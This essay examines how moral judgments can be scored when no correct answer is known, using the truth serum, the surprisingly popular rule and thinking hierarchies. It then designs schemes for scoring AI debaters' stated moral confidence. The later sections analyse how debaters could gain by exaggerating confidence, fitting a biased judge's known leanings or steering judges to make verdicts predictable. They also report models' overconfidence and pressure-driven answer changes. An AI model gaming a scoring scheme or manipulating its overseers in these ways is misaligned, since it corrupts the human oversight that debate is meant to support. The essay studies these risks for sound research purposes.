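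An organiser could still test for sycophancy on moral claims, because the test only compares a model's answers with and without the user's opinion. A model that rejected every claim would pass, and Mytsyk and colleagues noticed that kind of failure only by checking accuracy. On moral claims, the organiser could instead look for it by asking whether octopus farming is wrong and, in a separate conversation, whether it is acceptable.

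## What does a high score on a moral question show?

A judge who scores well for calling octopus farming wrong may have said what she really thinks, known what other people think, or been right about octopus farming. The scoring methods give her a reason to be honest and, in some versions, to predict other people accurately. Whether her score is also evidence about right and wrong depends on why people hold their moral opinions, which the methods don't establish.

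### What earns the points

Under the Bayesian truth serum, the prediction score measures knowledge of other people's opinions. A judge could toss a coin for her own verdict and still get a perfect prediction score by correctly predicting what percentage of the pool would say "wrong".

That kind of knowledge is useful. In Behavioral Scientist's *Why We Should Crowdsource AI Ethics (and How to Do So Responsibly)*, members of the team behind the Moral Machine, a website that gathered people's judgments about a moral dilemma, argue that such data can tell policymakers what their constituents think, though they deny that whatever is popular is right. Language models have some of this knowledge too. In *Beyond Human Judgment*, Skorski and Landowska (2025) had models mark which moral values, such as care or loyalty, a text expressed. The models typically ranked in the top quarter of human annotators,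 and they missed 19% of the moral content on average, compared with 53% for the humans. But the researchers estimated the correct answers from the annotators' own labels, so the result shows that the models can recognise what people generally take to be moral language.

A single high score can't identify an honest judge. In state A, where 90% of the pool finds the farming wrong, everyone who says "wrong" gets an information score of +0.20, including a dissenter who is lying, while an honest dissenter gets −0.95. The serum makes honesty the better bet only before anyone knows the state of the pool. Over a hundred claims like the octopus claim, each with its own state of opinion, an honest judge would average about +0.08 and a judge who always said "wrong" about −0.03. The honest judge would almost always finish ahead, provided the others were honest too.

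According to Kong and Schoenebeck, the serum rewards the information that a judge's answer gives about the pool as a whole, beyond what one random peer's answer already gives.

### From opinion to wrongness

States A and B are states of opinion. Someone who starts out 50% sure that octopus farming is wrong should therefore become more confident on learning that the pool is in state A only if that state is more likely when the farming is wrong than when it isn't.

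| Chance of state A if the farming is wrong | Chance of state A if it is not wrong | How sure she should now be that it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 90% |
| 60% | 40% | 60% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 60% | 40% |

States A and B are equally likely overall in every row, so the judges make the same predictions and earn the same scores whichever row is correct. No amount of scoring data could therefore show which row that is. Someone who treats a high score as evidence of wrongness is already assuming that one of the top two rows is correct, and has to defend that assumption on other grounds.

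The serum works just as well on questions of taste, where there is nothing to discover beyond people's preferences. *Collective Revelation* notes that such mechanisms can get honest answers to whether people prefer red or white wine, as long as everyone knows how such tastes are distributed. If the share of drinkers who preferred red were either 90% or 50%, their scores would exactly match the octopus judges' scores. Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, presented his method as a way to get truthful answers when the objective truth is unknowable, which is a more modest aim than discovering that truth.

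### Four theories of morality, one score

Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. They therefore think one row of the table is correct, and they hope it is one of the top two. The best argument for this hope is that people form moral opinions partly by thinking, and that careful thinking leads towards the truth more often than away from it. Even a weak tendency would give the score some value, as the 60% row shows. Bourget and Chalmers say in *Philosophers on Philosophy* that philosophers' views might offer some guidance if philosophy has any tendency to converge on the truth.

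Evolution offers a rival explanation. *Majoritarian Philosophy*, a blog discussion about deferring to philosophers on moral realism, asks whether a wide range of intelligent species would evolve moral intuitions with anything substantial in common. One contributor thinks it is obvious why humans would evolve to project their moral preferences onto the world. If people would have had the same intuitions whatever the moral facts were, the 50% row is the right one. The philosopher Sharon Street has made this kind of argument against realism. Realists can reply that evolution didn't equip people for advanced mathematics either, and that reasoning has taken people well beyond their initial intuitions. A realist has to win this dispute about where moral opinions come from before relying on the score.

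Expressivists think that calling octopus farming wrong expresses an attitude, such as disapproval, and does not describe a fact. On this view, the octopus question is much like the wine question. Once an organiser has got people to express their real attitudes, there is nothing more to find out, so the missing outcome is no longer a problem. However, expressivists such as Simon Blackburn also want to make sense of saying "I might be wrong about this". Roughly, a person who says this is allowing that her attitude might change if she became better informed or more sympathetic. An expressivist who admired how a pool of judges had formed their attitudes could therefore take their verdict as a reason to rethink her own. But her admiration is itself a moral attitude, which she must already hold before the verdict can give her that reason.

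PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy, collected both inputs that the surprisingly popular rule needs for this dispute when it surveyed philosophers' views and asked them to predict the results. On many questions the average prediction was off by 20 points or more. For example, philosophers expected 32% of their colleagues to say that aesthetic value is objective, and 54% did. They also underestimated support for moral cognitivism, the theory that moral judgments are beliefs that can be true or false, which expressivists have traditionally denied. The rule would therefore select both cognitivism and the objectivity of aesthetic value as correct. I doubt this would change many expressivists' minds, and it needn't, because the rule is reliable here only if more philosophers accept cognitivism when it is true than would if it were false. A simpler explanation for the underestimates is that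 philosophers are poor at guessing each other's opinions, as Bourget and Chalmers (2013) concluded in *What Do Philosophers Believe?*

Relativists hold that moral claims are true or false relative to a community's standards, much as an object moves or stays still relative to a frame of reference (the comparison is Gilbert Harman's). For them, knowing what other people think is a large part of knowing what is right. Stuart_Armstrong (2017), in *Why is the surprisingly popular answer correct?*, suggests that people asked a question like "is killing wrong?" are in practice likely to answer whether it is wrong by widely shared moral criteria. Anthropologists already have a method for questions like that, called cultural consensus theory. As McCoy and Prelec describe it, researchers use the agreement between people's answers to estimate both the "culturally correct" answers and how well each person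 knows them. As a rough check on whether the group has a single set of correct answers, they test whether the strongest pattern in the agreement is at least three times as strong as the next.

A relativist could run that check before scoring anyone. If the campaigners and the fishmongers failed it, a score from a mixed pool would not reflect either community's morality. Even within one community, the majority can misapply its own standards. For example, people who condemn needless cruelty may approve of octopus farming only because they have never seen the tanks.

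Other philosophers identify moral truth with what suitable judges would agree on. Roderick Firth's ideal observer, for example, knows all the non-moral facts, vividly imagines everyone's experience and takes nobody's side. This theory is the most natural fit for the surprisingly popular rule, which can match the ideal verdict when a minority is already closer to the ideal than the majority. Suppose a fifth of the pool has watched film of octopus farms and turned against them, while the rest haven't seen it and expect almost no opposition. The rule picks "wrong", which may be what the others would say if they watched the film too. But if everyone in the pool is partial to their own species, there is no impartial minority for the rule to find. And if ideal judges would never agree about octopuses, this theory implies that there is no moral truth about them, but the rule will usually pick an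 answer anyway.

### Abolitionists and a cruel sect

Suppose 10% of a slaveholding society thinks slavery is wrong. The other 90% guess that 5% think so, and the abolitionists, who know one another, guess 10%. The average prediction is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 10% = 5.5%. Abolitionism is more popular than predicted, so the "surprisingly popular" rule would pick the right answer even though 90% of the society disagrees with it.

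Now suppose the 10% belong to a sect that regards torturing outsiders as a duty, and the guesses stay the same. The sect's view is surprisingly popular too. Under the truth serum, its members earn an information score of +0.62, while everyone else gets −0.05. They also do better on predictions, because they know how many of them there are. A reader commenting on Stuart_Armstrong's post had a similar worry about homeopathy as a cure for cancer, since believers know that most people disagree with them, but most people may not know how many believers there are.

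The theorem behind the rule requires a view to have more supporters if it is true than if it is false. This means that fewer people would have opposed slavery if slavery had been permissible, and fewer would have joined the sect if torture weren't a duty. We can test whether a society accepts such a claim by imagining that the poll is published. In the theorem's model, everyone knows how many supporters the view would have in each case, so the 10% figure would settle the question and convert everybody. But nobody would take up torture on learning that the sect was twice as big as they had thought. I can't picture many slaveholders freeing anyone on learning the same about abolitionists either, so in both cases the 5% guess was just a mistake about the number of supporters.

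Publishing the poll would also change the rule's result. If everyone predicted 10% the next time, abolitionism would no longer be surprisingly popular, although nothing about slavery would have changed. If a panic about secret abolitionists raised the average prediction to 15%, the rule would favour slavery.

An organiser needs an assumption about how people came to hold each view to tell the two minorities apart. Abolitionists such as Thomas Clarkson collected sailors' testimony about conditions on slave ships and used it to win people over. If people tend to turn against slavery as they learn what it involves, while the sect keeps its recruits only by cutting them off from its victims, that is a good reason to trust the abolitionists more. But that reason comes from history, not from votes or predictions. Someone also has to decide which facts people ought to learn. A slaveholder would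 have wanted them to study the price of sugar, and it takes a moral argument to explain why conditions on the ships matter more.

### When a whole society is wrong

If 99% of a society accepts slavery and everyone predicts that figure, neither answer is surprisingly popular. The numbers would look the same in a society where 99% of people correctly thought that slavery was wrong. Prelec and colleagues accept that their rule is limited by the evidence respondents have, and suggest making this explicit by asking which answer is more likely "given current evidence". An organiser could ask whether octopus farming is wrong given the arguments now available. This is a fair way to claim less for the result, but it helps less if the available arguments rest on falsehoods that everyone believes, as many defences of slavery did.

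Statistical methods that infer the truth from people's disagreements have to assume in advance that error isn't widespread. The model that Skorski and Landowska used starts from a weak assumption that annotators are right more often than wrong. If someone swapped the two labels, so that every text the model classed as expressing care now counted as not expressing it, and treated the reliable annotators as reliably mistaken, the model would fit the data just as well. Only the starting assumption favours the original labels. That assumption is safe for a question like whether a tweet expresses care, because ordinary speakers largely determine what counts as expressing care, but a moral realist can't safely make it for every moral question in every society.

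Shared error is less of a problem for relativists. They hold that a community's most basic standards make moral claims true, so the community can't be mistaken about those standards. Many philosophers see this as a reason to reject relativism. Relativism seems to imply that an abolitionist who rejected her society's basic standards was wrong at the time and became right only when enough people joined her.

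### Do different traditions share a prior?

McCoy and Prelec admit that the common prior is "not entirely correct" even for factual questions, though it was a reasonable approximation in their studies of American state capitals. They used their model to estimate how likely people thought each city was to be the capital before drawing on any private knowledge. These estimates rose with the number of web pages that mentioned the city and state together (correlations of 0.48 to 0.55). People who have seen the same maps and news stories end up with similar expectations. People from different moral traditions have often read different books and talked to different neighbours. Even the philosophers in the PhilPapers survey, who share a profession, misjudged each other badly.

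This affects the result as well as the incentives. Suppose 90% of campaigners and 20% of fishmongers say that octopus farming is wrong. Each group generalises too much from the people it knows, so the campaigners expect 80% of the pool to say "wrong" and the fishmongers expect 30%.

| Campaigners in the pool | Actual share who say "wrong" | Average prediction | Surprisingly popular answer |
|---|---|---|---|
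| 30% | 41% | 45% | Not wrong |
| 50% | 55% | 55% | Neither |
| 70% | 69% | 65% | Wrong |

The organiser can get either answer by choosing which part of town to recruit from. A simple majority vote has the same weakness, but the surprisingly popular rule was meant to improve on majority votes.

McCoy and Prelec suggest relaxing the assumption that everyone shares a prior, so that only people with the same signal must start from the same expectations. They add that a model couldn't simply let each person have their own prior. Because the serum sorts people by their expectations, regardless of their reasons, a utilitarian and a Kantian who object to octopus farming on different grounds can count as having the same signal, while two utilitarians can count as having different ones.

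This is a drawback for a realist. When two people reach the same verdict from different premises, their agreement is better evidence than if both had relied on the same argument, just as two witnesses are more convincing if they haven't talked to each other. McCoy and Prelec's model doesn't allow for people giving the same answer because of different information, although they sketch an extension in which several kinds of signal can lead to each answer. Using the extension would also require a way to tell which kinds of signal are more common when the answer is true.

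### Can the wiser side predict the other?

Another way to tell the abolitionists from the sect might be to test which group understands the other. In their slides, Qiu and colleagues say that people with more information can simulate people with less, but not the other way around. In the simplest version of the test, Alice counts as the better expert if she can predict Bob's answer and he can't predict hers.

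Kong, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Eliciting Thinking Hierarchy without a Prior*, tested a version of this on 152 questions about mathematics, the board game Go, general knowledge and Chinese characters. Each person gave an answer and guessed what other people would answer. The researchers' algorithm ranks the answers so that, as far as possible, people who give higher-ranked answers predict the lower-ranked ones and not the other way round. On the puzzle about the rolling circle, it ranked the right answer, four, first, although only 16 people gave that answer and 134 gave the wrong answer, three. Its top answer was right on 134 of the 152 questions, while the most common answer was right on 116. On a question about the river between North Korea and China, it ranked the right answer first when only three people had given it and 74 had given the most common wrong one.

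These are impressive results for a method that uses no knowledge of the subject. But the better-informed people couldn't predict everyone's answers. In a probability puzzle about taxis, people who gave the right answer of 41% foresaw the common mistake of 80% but not the stranger mistakes of 12% and 20%, which people who had answered 80% did foresee.

The method works on the circle puzzle because most people who reach "four" probably thought of "three" on the way, so they remember the mistake. Something similar can happen in ethics. A man who ate octopus for years before giving it up knows how he used to think about it, while a lifelong octopus eater may have no idea why he stopped. John Stuart Mill similarly argued that the people to trust when comparing two pleasures are those who know both.

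But people also change their minds in the other direction. A former vegan who now works on an octopus farm can predict what vegans will say, while they may find her baffling. The test would rank her above them because it rewards people for having held the other view first. It would also favour the cruel sect, whose members grew up in ordinary society and know how ordinary people think, while outsiders can't imagine what goes on in the sect. People who answer at random are the hardest to predict, and Qiu and colleagues warn that rewarding people for being unpredictable would encourage random answers.

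The comparison between past and future, which Qiu and colleagues leave as an open question, has the same problem. We can read what people in 1750 wrote about slavery, but they couldn't read what we write, which would give us an advantage in predicting them even if morality had got worse since then. The advantage may be smaller than it looks, because most surviving books are by educated people, and a modern reader might do badly at guessing when an eighteenth-century gentleman would feel obliged to fight a duel. Earlier writers also helped form later opinions, so a prediction may come true partly because people read it.

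A fairer test would compare people living now who had spent the same amount of time studying each other's traditions. If the campaigner could then state the fishmonger's views accurately but he couldn't state hers, she would have shown that she understood the disagreement better. I'd count that slightly in her favour. Qiu and colleagues note that the inference from prediction to information depends on honesty, a shared prior and correct reasoning, and two moral traditions may well start from different priors.

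### What could an organiser reasonably claim?

An organiser could restrict the panel to people who plausibly share a prior, such as moral philosophers or members of one religion. The theorems would then apply better, but the method may reveal less. In the study of skin lesions, the surprisingly popular rule's advantage was not statistically significant. Scientific American's *Hive Mind* attributes this to the participants all being experts, which narrowed the range of knowledge in the crowd. Members of a restricted panel can also still share influences that have little to do with the truth. Bourget and Chalmers found that philosophers' views correlate with their age, gender and nationality.

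The organiser can also break the claim into parts. Suppose the campaigner and the fishmonger are both 80% sure that farmed octopuses suffer. The campaigner is 95% sure that the farming is wrong if they do and 70% sure if they don't, which makes her 90% sure overall. The fishmonger's figures are 24% and 4%, which make him 20% sure. The organiser can try to score them on whether octopuses suffer, since new evidence should move both their estimates in the same direction. But they already agree on that question, and if scientists proved that octopuses do suffer, the campaigner would go up to 95% and the fishmonger to 24%, leaving them about as far apart as before. Splitting the claim at least shows them that they disagree about how much suffering matters, so they don't need to argue about whether octopuses suffer.

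The organiser could also score reasons. Kong and colleagues asked a class why bar chairs are high, a question with more than one good answer. The most common answer was that the bar counter is high, but their method ranked another answer first: high chairs allow better eye contact with people who are standing. Asking people why octopus farming is wrong, and what reasons they expect others to give, might bring up a reason that most of the pool had overlooked. People could then judge that reason for themselves, so the organiser wouldn't have to claim that a high-ranking reason was a good one.

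The most defensible claim is that the score encouraged people to be sincere. This claim is compatible with all four theories of morality, and it applies equally to an honest abolitionist and an honest slaveholder. It depends on the assumptions about priors, which the organiser can partly check from the reports. In the octopus example, everyone who says "wrong" predicts that 76% of the pool will agree. If people who gave the same verdict in a real pool made predictions anywhere from 30% to 95%, some of them might be bad at guessing percentages. Others probably had expectations that made lying the better strategy, and the organiser shouldn't assume that using the serum made their verdicts honest.

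## How could AI debaters' stated moral confidence be scored?

Nobody appears to have built or proposed a scheme for scoring the confidence that AI debaters state in moral claims, but researchers have built several of the parts.

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, used logarithmic scores in debates between people about stories that the judge had not read. The judge earned log₂ of the probability they gave to the correct answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round. Each debater earned log₂ of the judge's final probability for their assigned answer. If the judge gave one answer 80%, its defender scored −0.32 and the other debater scored −2.32. The debaters' scoring rule would also work for a debate about octopus farming, because it needs only the judge's probability, but it rewards debaters for persuading the judge, whatever they believe.

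*Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) comes closer. It trains models to state a numerical confidence in each answer they give in a debate, and rewards high confidence in correct answers and low confidence in incorrect ones. This requires known answers. *AI safety via market making* proposes a method without that requirement, training one model to predict what a person will think of a question at the end of a discussion while a second model tries to change the person's mind. *From Competition to Coordination* (2025) develops the idea for groups of language models.

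The four designs compared here combine such parts with the mechanisms for scoring reports when no answer is known. The designs are untested, and their scores come from assumed numbers. In each, an AI debater argues that octopus farming is wrong and says it is 80% confident.

### What does "80% confident" mean?

If a debater says it is 80% confident that octopus farming is wrong, it may be stating its credence, which is the probability it assigns to the claim being true. It may instead mean that the reasons against octopus farming are much stronger than the reasons for it, or that about 80% of people would agree with the claim. The first two meanings differ because a debater could be 95% sure that the farming is wrong but think that the reasons against it only slightly outweigh the reasons for it.

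Researchers already distinguish between agreement with a moral judgment and certainty about it. In the experiment behind *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, people judged real disputes posted on Reddit. Some then saw what percentage of the community agreed with them, and others saw what percentage on each side felt certain. A verdict can have 80% support even though few of its supporters are sure of it. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) compares the probability that a model gives to an action with the share of people who chose it, which treats the probability as expected agreement. Models that more often made the same choice as people did not always match those shares more closely.

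An organiser could ask for each quantity separately, but only expected agreement can be scored against an outcome. Suppose the debater's credence is 80%, it thinks there is a 60% chance that the judge of this debate will say "wrong", and it expects 70% of a later panel to say so.

### Scoring against the judge or a panel

The simplest design applies the Brier rule to the judge's immediate verdict. If a debater states 80% confidence that an act is wrong, its penalty is 0.04 if the judge says "wrong" and 0.64 otherwise. If the debater thinks there is a 60% chance that the judge will say "wrong", its expected penalty is 0.28. Stating 60% would minimize the expected penalty, at 0.24.

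When the judge is another language model, this number may have little to do with octopuses. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) had one model judge debates on 145 moral and opinion questions. It judged each question 24 times, with different debaters and with the speeches in both orders. On average, 84.5% of the judgments on a question matched the judge's more common answer, compared with about 58% if it had tossed a coin. A debater could therefore score well by learning which answers this judge already favored. In Carro and colleagues' 2026 study of factual debates, the average confidence of one weaker model, Gemma, was at least 93% in every condition. Yet in one of those conditions, its accuracy was 95% with the speeches in their original order and 29% with the order reversed. A debater facing that judge would do best to base its stated confidence on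 who spoke first.

The second design scores the debater's stated confidence r against the share s of panel members who later say "wrong". The penalty is (r − s)², so the debater minimizes its expected penalty by reporting the share it expects. Suppose it thinks that either 90% or 50% of a large panel will say "wrong", with equal probability. Stating 80% gives a penalty of 0.01 or 0.09, an average of 0.05, while stating 70% gives a penalty of 0.04 in both cases.

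The size of the panel changes only how much luck affects the score. An honest report of 70% has an expected penalty of 0.21 with one panel member and about 0.05 with 25. Stating 80% instead adds 0.01 in both cases. Paying 25 people £20 an hour to study a case for two hours would cost £1,000, so an organiser training a model on thousands of debates would have to send only a few of them to a panel.

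Both designs reward a forecast and not the debater's credence, as scoring against any later verdict does.

### Sorting confidence into bands

The Bayesian truth serum can be used to ask debaters for their own views, but two debaters are too few for it to work. Prelec's version for finite groups would exclude both of their answers, leaving none to count. Including both answers wouldn't help if the debaters had to take opposite sides, because the split would always be one to one.

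The organiser therefore needs more answers, such as 64 from the debater's own model or one from each of many models. Few respondents will give the same percentage, so each chooses a percentage band and predicts how many others will choose each band. Suppose the answers follow one of two patterns, which all respondents initially consider equally likely.

| Confidence that octopus farming is wrong | First pattern | Second pattern |
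|---|---|---|
| Under 50% | 10% | 40% |
| 50% to 70% | 30% | 30% |
| Over 70% | 60% | 30% |

A respondent in the top band gives the first pattern a probability of two-thirds and predicts shares of 20%, 30% and 50%. If everyone is honest, the top band ("over 70%") earns an information score of +0.25 in the first pattern and −0.35 in the second. The middle band always scores zero, because everyone correctly predicts 30% for it. The debater that is 80% confident expects +0.05 for the top band, zero for the middle one and −0.40 for the bottom one, so it should choose the top band.

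Scores differ little between neighbouring bands and not at all within a band, so 71% and 99% receive the same score. Narrower bands would distinguish them but would need more respondents. The serum's guarantee also fails if some respondents take "confidence" to mean credence and others take it to mean strength of reasons.

When many answers come from one model, the score partly measures how settled that model's opinion is. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) asked four models for repeated verdicts on the same moral scenarios. The more a model's verdicts on a scenario varied, the more likely its verdict was to change when the scenario or the instructions changed (correlations of 0.23 to 0.49). A judge could use that information, since a debater that claims 95% when its model usually gives a middling answer is probably exaggerating. But if all 64 answers fall in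 one band, and everyone predicted they would, they all score zero, so the organiser may need different models for variety.

### Helping an expert predict another model

The fourth design borrows the roles of source, target and expert from Qiu and colleagues, who scored models' answers, not debaters' stated confidence. The debater is the source and a second model is the target. A third model, the expert, predicts the target's band before and after seeing the debater's band.

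With the same two patterns, the expert first assigns probabilities of 25%, 30% and 45% to the bottom, middle and top bands. After seeing the debater's report of "over 70%", it changes them to 20%, 30% and 50%. The debater scores log(0.50/0.45), or +0.11, if the target is in the top band, zero if it is in the middle and −0.22 if it is at the bottom. The debater's expected score is +0.008 for reporting honestly and zero for claiming the middle band. That margin is about a sixth of the serum's, because one target gives less information about the pattern than a whole group does. An organiser would have to average over many claims or targets to distinguish the difference from luck.

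Two participants are enough in principle, but the target can't be an opponent speaking for an assigned side. If it were, the expert could predict the target's answer from the side alone, and the debater's answer would add nothing to the prediction. The two models also shouldn't answer after reading the same debate, because the transcript would give them a shared cue. The organiser needs to collect their answers privately before the debate.

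With n participants and m experts, the full method takes n²m rounds for each claim. That is 25 rounds for five models and one expert, and 1,200 for 20 models and three experts.

| Scored against | Inputs besides the debater's report | Score for stating 80% | Best report for this debater | Cost per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's verdict | One verdict | Penalty of 0.04 or 0.64 | 60% | Nothing beyond the debate |
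| Later panel | Share of the panel that says "wrong" | Penalty of 0.01 or 0.09 | 70% | About £1,000 for 25 people |
| Truth serum | Bands and predictions from many respondents | +0.25 or −0.35 | "Over 70%" | 64 short answers |
| Source, target and expert | Another model's band and the expert's predictions | +0.11, 0 or −0.22 | "Over 70%" | 25 rounds for five models |

The model fees should be small, since Prasad and Nguyen ran 240 three-round debates for $13. Only the last two designs give this debater a reason to report its own view, and only if the assumptions about shared expectations hold.

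### Asking before sides are assigned

A debater assigned to defend octopus farming will, like a barrister, say it is confident that the farming is acceptable. Because this stated confidence is part of arguing the assigned side, it makes little sense to score it as a belief.

In the original proposal, Irving and colleagues avoided this problem by letting both debaters choose their answers, even if they chose the same one. Two debaters could then both say "wrong" and argue about whether 60% or 80% is the right level of confidence. But debaters who choose their own side aren't always sincere. In Carro and colleagues' debates on moral and opinion questions, models rarely departed from their earlier opinions unless they were given a description of a judge who leaned the other way. So the organiser should ask each debater for its confidence before the debater knows its side or anything about the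 judge.

Simply being a debater can change a model's answer. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (Radharapu, Revel and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on questions that people disagree about, including moral dilemmas. The models were fairly neutral when answering directly but much more likely to take a stance when debating or judging, although a neutral verdict or tie was always available. A model that would give a probability of 50% when asked directly might therefore give 80% in a debate.

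Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, in *Writeup*, set a useful precedent for questioning a debater outside the debate. To stop debaters from changing what an ambiguous claim meant once an opponent attacked it, their rules let the opponent question a copy of the debater from an earlier point, which doesn't know how the argument has developed. Human debaters need a partner waiting outside the room or an agreement to go back and replay the debate, but with a language model the organiser only has to start a new conversation. Barnes and colleagues let the questioner ask roughly ten times and choose which answer to show. For stated confidence, the organiser should use the average, because otherwise the opponent will show the judge whichever number looks worst for the debater.

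A confidence estimate made before the debate can't reflect anything raised in it. The organiser could show the transcript to a fresh copy of the model that was never assigned a side and ask it for a second estimate. If confidence falls from 80% to 60% after the copy reads the opponent's case, the judge learns something neither debater has a motive to admit.

### When exaggeration still pays

A private number helps the judge only if the judge eventually sees it, and then the debater has a reason to inflate it. Suppose the debater's total reward is

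V × P(win) + w × S,

where V is the payment for winning, P(win) is the chance of winning, S is the confidence score and w is its weight. Let q be the number that would maximise the confidence score alone, and r the number the debater states. If every extra percentage point of stated confidence raises the chance of winning by k points, then under the Brier rule the part of the expected reward that depends on r is

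Vkr − w(r − q)².

This is largest at r = q + Vk/(2w). As long as sounding confident helps at all, the debater does best to exaggerate, unless its honest number is already 100%. A larger weight w only makes the exaggeration smaller. A small exaggeration barely lowers the expected score under a proper scoring rule, because the penalty grows with the square of the distance from the honest number, but even the first extra point of confidence gains votes.

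Suppose a win is worth 1, the debater's honest confidence is 80%, and stating 90% instead would raise the chance of winning by two percentage points, so k is 0.2.

| Weight on the confidence score | Best report under the Brier rule | Best report under the logarithmic rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 100% | 88% |
| 1 | 90% | 83% |
| 10 | 81% | 80% |

The logarithmic rule reduces exaggeration more at the same weight because it penalizes misplaced certainty more heavily. A weight of 10 nearly removes the exaggeration under either rule, but the debater then has little to gain from arguing well, so the judge may hear a weaker case.

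A judge who knew all these numbers could correct for the exaggeration. With the Brier rule and a weight of 1, debaters add ten points, so the judge could subtract ten. This correction would fail near the top of the scale, where debaters with honest numbers of 90% and 97% would both say 100%. It would also fail if the judge didn't know how much each debater expected to gain by sounding sure.

The designs that use bands give debaters a weaker incentive to be honest. If a debater that belongs in the middle band claims the top one, its expected score falls by 0.05 under the serum and by 0.008 under the source-and-target method. With a win worth 1 and a weight of 1 on the score, the debater gains from lying if the lie raises its chance of winning by more than 5 percentage points under the serum, or 0.8 percentage points under the source-and-target method. The organiser should at least show the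 judge only the band, because a debater could otherwise raise its stated confidence from 75% to 99% without losing any score.

Opponents' arguments might instead discourage some of the overconfidence. Irving and colleagues suggest that when a case rests on several weak pieces of evidence, debaters should state how confident they are in each point. An opponent could then attack a weak point only if the debater had overstated it. If judges punish overstatement enough, sounding more confident lowers the chance of winning, and k becomes negative. This could work for the claim that octopuses feel pain in their tanks, because an opponent can cite studies that the debater ignored. An opponent has less evidence to cite when arguing that 80% is too high for "octopus farming is wrong".

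*Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (2025) studies how a judge should pick the winner when debaters care only about winning and the true state of the world limits the arguments each side can make. In one example, two economists try to persuade a politician by citing countries that support their case. Even an arbitrary rule, such as favouring examples from countries with seven-letter names, could help the politician, because the side with more examples is more likely to have one. But a debater can state 95% confidence whatever the facts are, so the number is informative only if stating it carries a risk.

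The organiser could also separate the two rewards by rewarding one copy of the model for winning and another copy, which never argues, for its confidence score. This removes the formula's conflict between the rewards within each debate, as long as neither copy benefits from the other's reward. If the copies share the same weights, however, training one to win could still change the other's stated confidence.

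### Confidence rises even in private

Removing the reason to bluff doesn't make models' confidence accurate. Prasad and Nguyen kept most of their debaters' bets on winning private to remove that reason, but in 61.7% of debates between different models, both sides finished at least 75% sure of winning. Average confidence rose from 64.1% to 75.2% when models debated identical copies of themselves, and still rose to 57.1% when models were told their chance was exactly 50%. Average opening confidence was 63.5% when bets were public, so privacy made almost no difference. Telling models to consider how the opponent could win helped more, cutting the usual rise in confidence from about ten points to three.

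American college debaters in an earlier study also overestimated their chances of winning, putting them at 65% on average, but their estimates varied much more. Prasad and Nguyen assigned the sides, so an AI debater could also have been sincerely sure it would win while doubting the position it was defending.

In newer studies, models report their confidence in the answer itself, usually while several of them try to agree on a question whose correct answer the researchers know. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) found that confidence rose by 5.5 points when the final answer was right and by 10.5 points, to nearly 90%, when it was wrong. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), models that were at least 90% confident after discussion were right about 58% of the time, while those between 60% and 70% confident were right 63% of the time. Their confidence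 correlated far more strongly with what they had said in the first round (0.69) than with whether they were right (0.10).

Discussion can also make stated confidence less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) compared models that discussed their answers with each other to models that reviewed their own work alone. On one set of hard exam questions, a Qwen model working alone was 4.2 points more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. After discussion, the gap was 1.4 points. This is another reason to record the first confidence rating before the debate starts.

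Calibration can help when there are known answers to calibrate against. *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression* (2025) found that raw confidence often failed to show which of two models had more knowledge. For one pair of models, calibrating their confidence scores raised their debate accuracy from 80.1% to 83.5%.

### Debates on contested questions

Debate has helped people judge some controversial claims. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), human judges' Brier penalty fell from 0.272 to 0.231 after they followed a debate, but rose from 0.266 to 0.335 when a single AI adviser argued one side. Always answering 50% would have given a penalty of 0.25, so debate took the judges from slightly worse than that to slightly better. These penalties could be calculated because the claims, though controversial, were factual.

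On moral questions, researchers can measure only whether models change their answers, whom they persuade and how closely they match human opinion. Carro and colleagues found that models were more persuasive when they argued for their stated beliefs. This may not show that sincerity helps a debater win, because the judge was also a language model and may have shared the debaters' opinions. When a different model compared individual arguments without being told which were sincere, it rated the insincere ones as clearer and more relevant.

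When a model changes its verdict during a debate, the change may reflect how readily that model revises its views more than how strong the argument was. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), pairs of models discussed everyday moral dilemmas. In one pairing, Gemini changed its first verdict in 41.2% of dilemmas, while its opponent did so in 0.6%. If both had stated 80% confidence at the start, that figure would have indicated a much firmer verdict from the opponent than from Gemini.

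High confidence doesn't guarantee that a model will keep its answer under pressure either. *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026) pressured models by citing experts or majority opinion. The models changed 41% of the moral answers and 19% of the factual answers that they had first given with more than 90% confidence. On moral questions, pressure towards the answer the researchers counted as right changed the models' answers about as often as pressure away from it. The high-confidence comparison covered only six models, and chance could explain the gap between moral and factual answers (p = 0.078).

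Todorov, Müller and colleagues, in *The Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*, had five models vote on 1,000 dilemmas in which a driverless car must harm one group or another. The models then discussed each case until they agreed or had completed five rounds. They were unanimous on 36.4% of the dilemmas before discussion and 94.7% after it. Their average distance from the preferences of people who had answered similar dilemmas also grew, from 0.209 to 0.315. The largest change was on choices between humans and animals, where the distance rose from 0.030 to 0.368 as the models settled on simple rules such as always saving the humans.

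The people in that comparison had not discussed the dilemmas, so the models may have moved away from public opinion for good reasons. Either way, scoring against a human panel that shared those people's preferences would penalise debaters for predicting that the panel would agree with the models' new consensus. The source-and-target method could instead reward debaters for sharing that consensus if the organiser collected their reports after the discussion.

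## Would a scored debater predict the judges or try to move them?

A proper scoring rule rewards honesty only if the forecaster can't affect the outcome. Weather forecasting meets this condition because a forecast doesn't change the weather. But a debater's job is to change what the judge decides. If its confidence score depends on the verdict, it can raise the score by predicting the verdict better or by making the verdict easier to predict.

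### One-sided judges are easier to predict

Suppose a debater knows there is a probability v that the judge will say octopus farming is wrong, and honestly reports v. Its expected Brier penalty is v(1 − v). A weather forecaster can't reduce this penalty by changing the weather, but a debater can reduce it by persuading the judge, if that moves v closer to 0 or 1.

| Chance that the judge says "wrong" | Expected Brier penalty | Expected logarithmic penalty |
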